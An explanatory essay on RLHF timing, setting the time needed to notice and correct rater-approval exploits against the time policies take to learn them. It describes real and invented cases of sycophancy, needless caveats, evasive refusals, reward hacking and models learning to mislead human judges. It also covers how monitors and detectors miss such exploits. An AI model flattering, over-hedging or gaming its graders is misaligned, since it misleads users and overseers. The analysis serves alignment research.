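# How Fast Rater Guidelines Can Be Revised Compared with How Fast AI Policies Find Exploits

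## What has to happen between an exploit and a corrected reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a test, such as tact or clarity. They pay raters, often through an outside company, to make these judgements. The raters work from rater guidelines, which are written instructions on what makes one response better than another.

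A model trained on approval can learn behaviour that wins approval without being any better. To correct this, the developer has to change what training rewards. Several people have to handle that change before it reaches the model, and training can continue in the meantime. Whether the correction arrives early or late depends on the steps that the developer and the model each have to go through.

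### The training loop

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the now-standard form of the loop in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. The model in training is called the policy, and can be thought of as a rule for producing responses to prompts. It writes several responses to one prompt, and a rater judges them against each other. A judgement of which of two responses is better is called a comparison. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI's raters, about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

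Nobody could pay raters to judge every response that the policy produces in training, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. The usual formula, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also use, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

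If A scores one point higher, raters are expected to pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the comparisons as well as possible.

During the reinforcement learning that follows, the policy samples a batch of responses, called rollouts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Each such update is called an RL step. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, which slows both good and bad changes.

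This last stage can turn a mild preference among raters into something the policy does every time. Suppose raters choose a certain style 73% of the time, other things being equal. The reward model scores that style one point higher, and training the policy to maximize its score then favors using the style in every response.

The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note that developers could run all the stages of RLHF at once, but that with language models they often run them one after another. New guidelines therefore change the reward only after raters change their choices, developers train a new reward model on those choices, and that model replaces the old one. (The process would be shorter with an AI judge, a language model that scores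 responses against the written guidelines.) According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely make a single pass through these stages. Between passes, the policy still trains on the old standard.

### An invented case: the caveats

In an invented case, a developer trains an assistant under guidelines that favor honesty about uncertainty. A user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain. One response says yes and explains that the air pressure is lower there. Another gives the same answer but adds that conditions vary, the explanation may be incomplete and the user may wish to consult an expert. The raters prefer the second response because it admits more doubt, which seems to be what the guidelines call for. The reward model then gives caveats a higher score, and the policy soon adds them to all its responses, even when a question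 has one well-known answer.

The developer wanted caveats that tell a reader where an answer might be wrong, and the comparisons rewarded caveats of any kind.

Rater instructions may have contributed to InstructGPT's excessive hedging. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved, though Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility" and the reward model had picked this up. They did not train a second model under different instructions to check.

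### Two faults that can look the same

The caveats are an approval exploit, meaning behaviour that wins approval from raters, users or the reward model without being better by the developer's intended standard. This definition assumes that the developer's standard is the one that counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three views of what raters are for. On the first, raters only extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for, so the developer may overrule them freely. On the second, they supply independent evidence, so their disagreement is a reason for the developer to think again. On the third, they speak with authority for the wider public, so the developer cannot call their preference a fault just because the developer disagrees with it. The definition of an approval exploit fits the first view best, and so does the practice of giving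 raters detailed guidelines.

Even on that view, the guidelines can differ from the intended standard, and researchers sometimes know that they do. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

An approval exploit can come from either of two faults, and the remedy differs.

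A reward-model error is behaviour that the reward model scores highly but that raters would reject. It can occur even when every comparison is correct because, as Casper and colleagues explain, many different scoring rules fit the same set of comparisons. For example, a reward model may have learned to favour length because the better responses in its data happened to be longer. The policy then makes the problem worse by moving towards responses unlike any that raters have judged, where the reward model is least reliable. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe how quality usually rises early in training, then falls as the policy exploits the reward model's weaknesses and its answers become repetitive or overcautious.

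Fresh comparisons under the old guidelines can repair this, because the raters' judgement was not at fault. The comparisons should be on-policy, meaning that raters judge responses from the current policy, so that the new data covers the kinds of responses that were scored wrongly. The repair is seldom complete. Wolf and colleagues repeated the loop four times in a simulation and found that exploitation of the reward model shrank but did not disappear. A larger reward model stood in for the raters, and its judgements were treated as correct, so the experiment tested only errors in the reward model, not mistakes by raters.

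A rater blind spot is an approval exploit that raters reward when they follow the current guidelines. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that an earlier assistant got stuck giving evasive replies after objectionable requests, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful input. More comparisons of the same kind would only have taught the reward model the same preference more precisely. The developer has to change the instructions first, but may not have seen the need. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some biases, such as flattery, often fall outside any criteria a developer would think to give raters.

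Overcautious answers can come from either the reward model or the guidelines, so the developer can't tell which is at fault from the behaviour alone. One test is to have raters use the current guidelines to compare pairs of responses that differ only in the suspect feature. If they prefer the plain answer about boiling water, the reward model is wrong, and if they prefer the one with caveats, the guidelines are. The test may well show some of both. It needs many pairs, since InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

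The distinction also determines whether the old comparisons can be reused unchanged. In the iterated method of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the developers mix new comparisons with the existing ones before training new reward models. This makes sense when the rating standard has not changed. But if raters had a blind spot, the old data still contains every vote for needless caveats, and the developer has to remove, relabel or outweigh those votes.

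Revising the guidelines will not fix every exploit. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. Those raters needed a better view, which new wording could not have given them. The caveat case is easier because raters can already see the caveats, so the guidelines only need to tell them to mark down the empty ones.

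### Correction time

Correction time is the wall-clock time from the first appearance of an exploit to the use of a corrected reward in training. For a rater blind spot it is the sum of five delays:

correction time = noticing + rewriting + retraining raters + collecting comparisons + retraining the reward model

A reward-model error skips the second and third.

| Delay | Ends when | Rater blind spot | Reward-model error |
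|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | the developer recognises the behaviour as a fault | yes | yes |
| Rewriting | the developer settles on new guidelines | yes | no |
| Retraining raters | raters apply the new guidelines consistently | yes | no |
| Collecting comparisons | the developer has enough judgements under the right standard | yes | yes |
| Retraining the reward model | the new reward model replaces the old one in training | yes | yes |

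Adding up the time each step takes assumes that each step waits for the one before it. Someone has to notice the exploit before the guidelines can be revised to address it, but the later steps can overlap. Developers can revise guidelines while retraining raters. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and amended instructions that proved confusing. Retraining can also overlap with collecting new comparisons. Lambert describes contracts in which comparisons arrive in batches and the early batches serve partly for calibration, so the buyer expects to discard more of them. Developers can train trial reward models on the first batches while later ones are still arriving. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a roughly similar process, in which both data collection and training procedures changed as labels accumulated.

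These steps can overlap only so far. A comparison can reflect the new standard only if the rater knew that standard when making it, and the final reward model cannot be ready until raters have made the last comparison that goes into it. If the wording changes again halfway through, the comparisons made before the change may be useless. When an outside company supplies the raters, it and the developer agree on the instructions before collection begins, which probably leaves less room for overlap. The sum of the five delays is therefore an upper bound on correction time, and the actual time depends on how much wasted work the developer will accept.

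Correction time ends when the corrected reward enters training, but the policy still produces the exploit at that point. Removing the behavior takes further RL steps and may fail. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, policies that carried over weights from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early exploitation, while restarting from the original model was robust. Users may therefore keep seeing the caveats after the correction time has ended.

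### Exploit time

On the other side, the quantity of interest is how long an exploit takes to go from rare to dominant. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, study this for coding tasks, where models learn to cheat automatic tests. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts show the exploit. If H(t) is the share of rollouts that show it at step t, onset is the smallest t for which H(t) ≥ 0.5. Their exploits involve no raters, but nothing in the definition depends on that. Exploit time follows from it:

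exploit time = RL steps from first appearance to onset × average wall-clock time per step

The threshold of one half is a convention, and a developer might reasonably worry at a tenth. Onset also varies between runs with identical settings, so an exploit time is better treated as a sample from a range than as a constant. For the caveats, the developer would also have to decide what to count, perhaps the share of answers to settled questions that carry an empty warning. Developers can't write that rule until they have noticed the problem, so they may learn the onset of an approval exploit only afterwards, by going back through saved rollouts.

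Exploit time has to be converted from steps to hours before anyone can compare it with correction time, because developers choose how much computation each step uses. Deng and colleagues, for example, varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64. In a hypothetical pair of runs with the same number of prompts per step, one reaches onset at step 100 with 64 rollouts per prompt, and the other at step 200 with 16. The first run takes half as many steps but generates twice as many responses by onset, so it may well take longer on the same hardware. Model size, response length and the number of processors also change the time per step.

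The human side of the process should be measured in wall-clock time rather than person-hours, because a second team of raters can shorten the wait for comparisons without reducing the work. Wall-clock time also includes the nights and weekends when raters are at home but the training run continues.

Exploit time and correction time are both measured from when the exploit first appears. If correction time is shorter, the corrected reward arrives while the exploit is still uncommon, rather than after it has become the policy's usual behaviour. In the caveat case, measurement probably starts at step zero, since almost any language model sometimes hedges before reinforcement learning begins.

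## How long does it take to notice that a policy is exploiting rater approval?

How long a company takes to notice a fault can be hard to measure, because people in the company notice it at different times. A tester may complain weeks before a manager agrees that anything is wrong, and even then nobody may know which reward caused the fault. The developer has to identify that reward before correcting it, so the search for the cause also counts towards correction time.

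OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to reconstruct three cases in which training rewarded a fault. Neither company attributes any of them to paid raters working from written guidelines, so they are only indirect evidence about rater blind spots. They still give a rough idea of how long such a fault can persist.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and agreed with them, even when they were angry or about to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the 27th the fault was clear. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which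 took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore recognized the problem three days after the release began (calculated from reported dates). But the flattery began before the release. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes a post from that Sunday in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), dates the earlier of these updates to late March. The March version was also the one that OpenAI restored. That same month, Altman received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. Based on these dates, the public had been using a flattering model for about a month before OpenAI treated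 the flattery as a fault (calculated). The policy must have learned to flatter earlier, during training, but OpenAI has not published when.

Some staff had doubts before the April release, but accounts of what they said differ. OpenAI reports that a few expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, part of the company had identified the problem before the release, and the remaining delay was the time it took to persuade the rest.

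OpenAI released the model despite those doubts because it did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Once OpenAI accepted that there was a fault, it found a cause within about two days. Its teams began the search on Monday, and on Tuesday its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback. A fuller account on Friday 2 May said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. The search was probably quick because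 the team had a short list of recent changes to check.

The clicks came from ordinary users, who had no rating instructions to follow. OpenAI could fix the problem by changing how much the clicks counted, without rewriting any guidelines.

### The goblins

A second fault at OpenAI, whose main symptom was overuse of the word "goblin", took longer to trace. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time, and the company did not investigate further for several months.

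With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase. A second analysis linked it to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response (calculated). OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that mentioned the creatures with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

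OpenAI does not say whether raters, a reward model or an AI judge produced that reward. Raters may have missed the problem and given goblins higher marks for seeming suitably nerdy, or an automatic scorer may have made an error no rater would have made.

OpenAI also doesn't say when it found the cause. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If it did so because of the link to the goblins, it took about four months to get from the first measurement to the source (calculated). Little of that time was spent detecting the habit, because OpenAI had counted the goblin mentions in November but had no reason to think they mattered.

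By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins had increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's responses had also gone into the example data for later training, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. A late discovery can therefore affect more than one model, because the exploit may already be in the next model's training data.

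### Claude Mythos Preview

The shortest delay is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes how the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic thinks it picked up the habit from tasks that did mention one. The model also piled on caveats and disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty, much like the assistant in the invented case about boiling water. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, from before the model had learned the behaviour, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn it again.

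The length of the rollback puts a ceiling on the noticing delay. The policy learned the behaviour after Anthropic saved the checkpoint, and Anthropic noticed before it stopped the run. In order of time:

checkpoint saved → first appearance → recognition → run stopped

The checkpoint and the stop were three days of training apart, so the behaviour was recognised at most three days after it first appeared. Those three days also include the time the policy took to learn it. If Anthropic chose an older checkpoint than necessary, to be safe, learning and recognition together took less than three days.

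This ceiling holds only if the checkpoint was clean, but a policy that addresses "the reviewer" once in ten thousand responses would look clean to almost anyone. The ceiling is also more certain for the notes than for the caveats, because Anthropic doesn't say when the caveats began. Three days of training may also take more than three calendar days if the run is interrupted.

The exploit in this case was also noticed, which makes the case easier to date. If nobody notices an exploit, there is no rollback to measure. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to cheat on its training tasks, and that the company did not detect this until late in training.

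| Case | First appearance | First warning | Recognition | Cause found | First appearance to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | late March 2025 or earlier | March 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | about a month or more (calculated) |
| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | by mid-March 2026 (assumed) | by mid-March 2026 (assumed) | up to about four months after the first measurement (calculated) |
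| Mythos Preview | within three days of training before the rollback | not published | February 2026 | not published | at most three days of training (calculated) |

Three cases that companies chose to publish cannot give an average delay. Much of the difference between them probably comes from the stage at which people were looking. Anthropic was watching the policy while it trained, whereas OpenAI recognised both of its faults in released products. Users can't complain about a model until the developer has trained, evaluated and released it, so if only users notice an exploit, the delay includes whatever remained of that process when the exploit first appeared.

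### Why approval metrics miss approval exploits

The flattering version of GPT-4o looked better than the existing model in an A/B test that OpenAI ran before release. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two responses, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had just started using the same kind of clicks as a training reward, so the model had been trained on something very close to what the test measured.

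An A/B test can favor a new version that is worse apart from its flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery makes the new version's responses one point more appealing to users, but the version is otherwise half a point worse than the old one. It comes out half a point ahead, which means users choose it about 62% of the time under the formula that turns reward scores into preferences. A bigger test would not help, because it would only make the developer more confident in the 62%.

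A reward-model error is easier to catch than a rater blind spot, because fresh human judgements fall while the reward model's scores keep rising. A rater blind spot makes both rise, so to notice it the developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on the same approval, such as known correct answers, a count of the suspect feature or the opinion of someone who knows the intended standard well. OpenAI's expert testers offered this kind of opinion, and they were right, but they had only an impression to weigh against a favourable statistic.

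### Whether raters could catch it by trying harder

If raters miss an exploit because they are careless, a developer might find it sooner by asking them to take more care. To study a question that bears on this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks with known correct answers, then had people judge responses from before and after the training.

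One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program to solve a given problem. For the story questions, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses, and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. For the programs, the reward was based on whether the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This stood in for human judgement because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

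The judges included 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and access to the story. The other 10 were students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The judges did not know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts. After training, correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three set-ups.

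| Set-up | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong responses accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People were much more willing to accept its wrong responses to these questions after training.

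The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the newer programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Their checks failed because the responses had changed. The story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which its incorrect programs could often pass. Wen and colleagues warn that because developers are also human, their spot checks may fail in the same way.

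The study is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found what they regard as major bugs, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and detail in a longer post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. During training, the policy received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that average about 5,000, so it usually lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

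They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, using step-by-step reasoning and a newer model with room for the relevant text, which they included. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they removed the text, accuracy was lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, which seems to depend on several details of the set-up. The first team replied that many developers cut long inputs short, and that real raters have no time to check a long document either.

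The critics did not repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model. They found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. They also accepted that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

The dispute is mainly about how a policy comes to mislead its judges, and even a flawed training run can produce misleading responses. Whatever caused the policy to write them, the people in the study accepted more wrong answers while trying just as hard. This suggests that collecting more judgements of the same kind is a poor way to notice the problem. The problem was detectable only because the study had correct answers to compare with. For the stories, these came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. A developer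 could similarly give a few people much longer with a small sample of responses. Each response would take longer to judge, but the developer might well notice the problem sooner.

### Automatic detectors

An automatic detector can check far more rollouts than any team of people, and it can run at any hour. Most published tests of detectors concern reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns reward without achieving what the developer wanted. Reward hacking includes exploiting rater approval, but also cheating on automatic tests, where no rater is involved.

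Detectors do well on known faults in ordinary conversation. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, gave GPT-4 a description of common faults, such as rambling, excessive caution and ignoring what the user wanted. Two experts judged 200 of the same responses against predefined descriptions, and GPT-4's judgments matched theirs 97.5% of the time. Such simple instructions did not work well for summaries, so the researchers used a statistical method for those and reached 95% agreement, also on 200 cases.

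Somebody has to describe a fault before a detector can look for it. Once a developer knows that its model overuses caveats, GPT-4 or a similar model can probably find every instance, but by then the delay in noticing is over. A detector with a list of known faults is most useful against an exploit that comes back.

The statistical method does not need such a list. Miao and colleagues designed a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into a set of numbers intended to keep only what matters for predicting raters' preferences. Before reinforcement learning, they record where the starting model's responses lie in this compressed space. During training, they measure how far each new response lies from that region, relative to how widely the original responses were spread (its Mahalanobis distance). They flag a response if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of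 the time. The share of flagged responses gives a running measure of how much the policy is exploiting the reward, and the developer can stop training when that share rises.

This method could detect an exploit that nobody has thought of. But it measures how unusual a response is, and an unusual response may just be better. The method may also be weakest on raters' blind spots, because the compressed space comes from raters' choices. If raters have always rewarded caveats, a response full of them might look like an ordinary good response. Miao and colleagues tested the method on faults that GPT-4 or human experts could identify, so their tests don't rule this out.

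Some detectors read the policy's internal activity instead of its text. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Their probe did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model, though a similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code.

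In coding tasks, detection accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to worse than a coin toss, depending on the task and what the detector can see. On the unambiguous short contest problems in *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no cheating that the researchers know of. *EvilGenie* cautions that detection is probably harder in larger codebases. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model saw the task, the transcript of an agent's work and the result, but no record of what happened on the computer. It was right only 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the reward hacking and flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs. A transcript shows what an agent tried to do, but that may not be enough to tell whether the attempt affected the score.

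Agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 judged the same runs and gave the same verdict on 93.6% of them. People then labelled a small set of runs, chosen mostly for their difficulty. Where the two models agreed, the human label matched theirs in only 18 of 23 cases. This figure understates the models' general accuracy because the runs were harder than usual, but new exploits may well be hard to judge too.

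Behaviour that fools a user can also fool a detector that treats the user's satisfaction as evidence of honest work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models missed reward hacking in transcripts partly because they relied too much on signs that the user was satisfied. They also tended to attribute hacks to poor engineering, even when a more direct prompt asked about reward hacking.

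### Correct warnings that people dismiss

Automated detection saves time only if people act on its warnings. At Anthropic, automated monitors check training environments, each of which combines tasks with a way of scoring them, and people decide what to do about those flagged. The company found that reviewers had dismissed some flawed environments as false positives, which left them in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic does not say how many there were or how much longer they stayed.

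The reviewers' scepticism is understandable, because most flags can be wrong while an exploit is still rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has AI judges score rollouts from 0 to 10 and sets the threshold so that 5% of rollouts without the exploit are flagged. If a judge reads 10,000 rollouts, and we assume that 1% show the exploit and that it catches 80% of those, it flags 80 rollouts correctly and 495 wrongly. About 86% of its flags are then wrong, and a reviewer who checks them will correctly conclude that most are mistakes. By onset, when half the rollouts show the exploit, 4,000 of 4,250 flags are right. Flags are therefore least reliable at the start, when a correct one would save the most time.

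Developers can learn more from the same judge by tracking the total number of flags. If none of the 10,000 rollouts showed the exploit, the judge would flag about 500, and chance would usually move that number by only 20 or so either way. In the example it flags 575, which is a clear sign that something has changed, even though a reviewer who opened any one flag would probably find nothing wrong. This works only if the judge's false alarm rate stays near 5% as the policy changes, which the developer would have to keep checking on human-labelled rollouts.

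Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers should then let fewer flawed environments through, but they will also spend longer on sound ones. In spring 2026, flawed environments were already appearing faster than the company could fix them.

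## How long does it take to rewrite the guidelines and retrain the raters?

Rewriting the guidelines won't fix a reward-model error, so it is worth spending a few days finding the cause before drafting a new rule.

### Testing whether the guidelines are at fault

Having ordinary raters compare responses with and without the caveats partly answers this, but the answer is clearer if experts judge the same pairs. The developer might pick 100 pairs in which the reward model scored a response with empty caveats higher than a plain one, then mix in unrelated pairs so that nobody can guess the purpose. Ordinary raters choose the better response in each pair under the current guidelines. Experts, meaning people who know the intended standard well, judge which response the guidelines favour as written and which is actually better.

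| Raters prefer | Experts say the guidelines favour | Experts say the better response is | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | plain | reward-model error | the comparisons |
| caveats | caveats | plain | rater blind spot | the guidelines, then the raters' training |
| caveats | plain | plain | raters misunderstand the guidelines | the raters' training |
| caveats | caveats | caveats | none, or a fault that the experts share | nothing yet |

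A developer can sometimes avoid a rewrite by asking experts how the guidelines apply. If raters are rewarding caveats that they should ignore under the existing guidelines, the developer needs a better tutorial rather than a new rule. If the raters split evenly, the wording is probably ambiguous.

Each pair needs several judgements, because single ones are unreliable. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarising Reddit posts, reports that one rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters did so 77% of the time. The experts need checking too, since the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on one set of summaries, though this rose to about 95% for comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can also lead people to the wrong answer, so experts should write down their choices before they talk.

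This test might have caught a fault in OpenAI's earlier summarisers, which copied heavily from the text. Raters liked the copying, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the contractor Scale AI handled quality control, and the researchers compared their own judgements with the raters' only afterwards. OpenAI changed how it trained and supervised raters for the 2020 project. The two papers appeared a year apart, but OpenAI also built larger models and changed its training methods in that time, so a year is only a loose upper limit on how long the changes to rater training and supervision took.

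### Writing the new rule

A good first step is to describe the fault using only things a rater can see. "Raters prefer responses with caveats even when the caveats would fit any answer" is better than "The model hedges too much," which gives raters nothing to look for. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem when they asked InstructGPT's raters whether a response was potentially harmful. The raters had to speculate about how someone might use the response, so the researchers dropped the question and asked narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content.

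In the invented case, the old rule might have been:

"Prefer the response that is more honest about its uncertainty."

The developer replaces it with:

"Reward a caveat only if it tells the reader when the answer could be wrong. If a caveat would fit almost any answer, treat it as padding and prefer an equally good response without it. Mark a response down if it leaves out a caveat the reader needs."

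The last sentence is meant to stop raters from punishing every caveat. The guidelines in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) similarly penalise summaries both for including trivial details and for omitting important ones.

A rule like this needs examples. For the question about water boiling on a mountain, raters should prefer the plain answer. The guidelines also need a counterexample where the caveat makes the answer better. If a user asks at what temperature water boils, "100°C at sea level, and less on a mountain" is better than "100°C", because the user learns from the caveat exactly when the short answer is wrong.

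The borderline cases take longer. Suppose a user asks how to hard-boil an egg in the mountains. Two responses advise boiling it three minutes longer than at sea level, but one adds that the exact time depends on the egg. This caveat identifies a possible source of error, but the user can't tell from it which eggs need more time or how much more. Some raters would reward it and others would call it padding. The developer might add a rule that a caveat must give the reader something to act on. Raters would then reward "large eggs need another minute" but not "depends on the egg".

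DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow are a published example of this kind of drafting. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. Some include exceptions. For example, Sparrow may not offer financial advice but may answer general questions about investment. Most of the harm rules came from earlier research on harmful language. The helpfulness rules, such as the one against unnecessary repetition, came from watching an earlier version of the model fail, which is closer to what a developer does after finding an exploit.

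Before testing a rule on raters, the experts label a small reference set, perhaps 100 pairs, and discuss their disagreements. OpenAI's researchers did something similar in 2020. They compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. The reference set later serves as an answer key, so a mistake in it can spread to every rater.

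### Measuring agreement in the pilot

A few raters then try the draft. Suppose that two of them read the same 100 caveats and mark each one as empty or useful, with these invented results:

| | Rater B: empty | Rater B: useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: empty | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: useful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90% of the caveats empty, and two people who did that at random would both say "empty" 81% of the time and both say "useful" 1% of the time. They would agree on 82% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

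kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The low figure reflects a real problem with the draft, which does not yet help raters tell a useful caveat from an empty one. At least one rater called 15 of the caveats useful, but both did so for only 5.

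Sparrow's raters agreed only 67% of the time when choosing the best of three responses. Glaese and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 for these raters, a similar measure that also works for larger groups. The invented raters agree far more often, but do no better than Sparrow's after correcting for chance.

The pilot should compare each rater's choices with the reference set as well as with other raters' choices, because raters who share a blind spot can agree with one another and still be wrong. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) therefore distinguishes raters' agreement with one another from their agreement with experts. The two can differ. InstructGPT's main raters, whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with its researchers, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a second group that had taken no screening test agreed 77% of the time.

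That comparison suits raters whose job is to extend the developer's judgement. If they instead represent the public, as in one of the views Coyne distinguishes, training them to match the developer would erase the opinions they were hired to provide.

If agreement is low, the developer looks at the disputed pairs, rewords the guidelines and runs the pilot again, preferably on new pairs the raters have not discussed.

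### How a new rule can create a new exploit

The new rule rewards caveats that specify when an answer could be wrong. A policy could satisfy it with precise but invented conditions, such as a warning that the advice about eggs doesn't apply in unusually dry weather. This sounds more useful than "conditions may vary", and a rater with only a few minutes might not check it. It could also mislead readers more than the old caveats did.

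The policy could also overcorrect. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model trained to refuse some requests for the sake of truthfulness or harmlessness could refuse innocent ones too. In the caveat case, raters who remember only that caveats are bad might start to favor confident answers even to questions nobody can answer with confidence.

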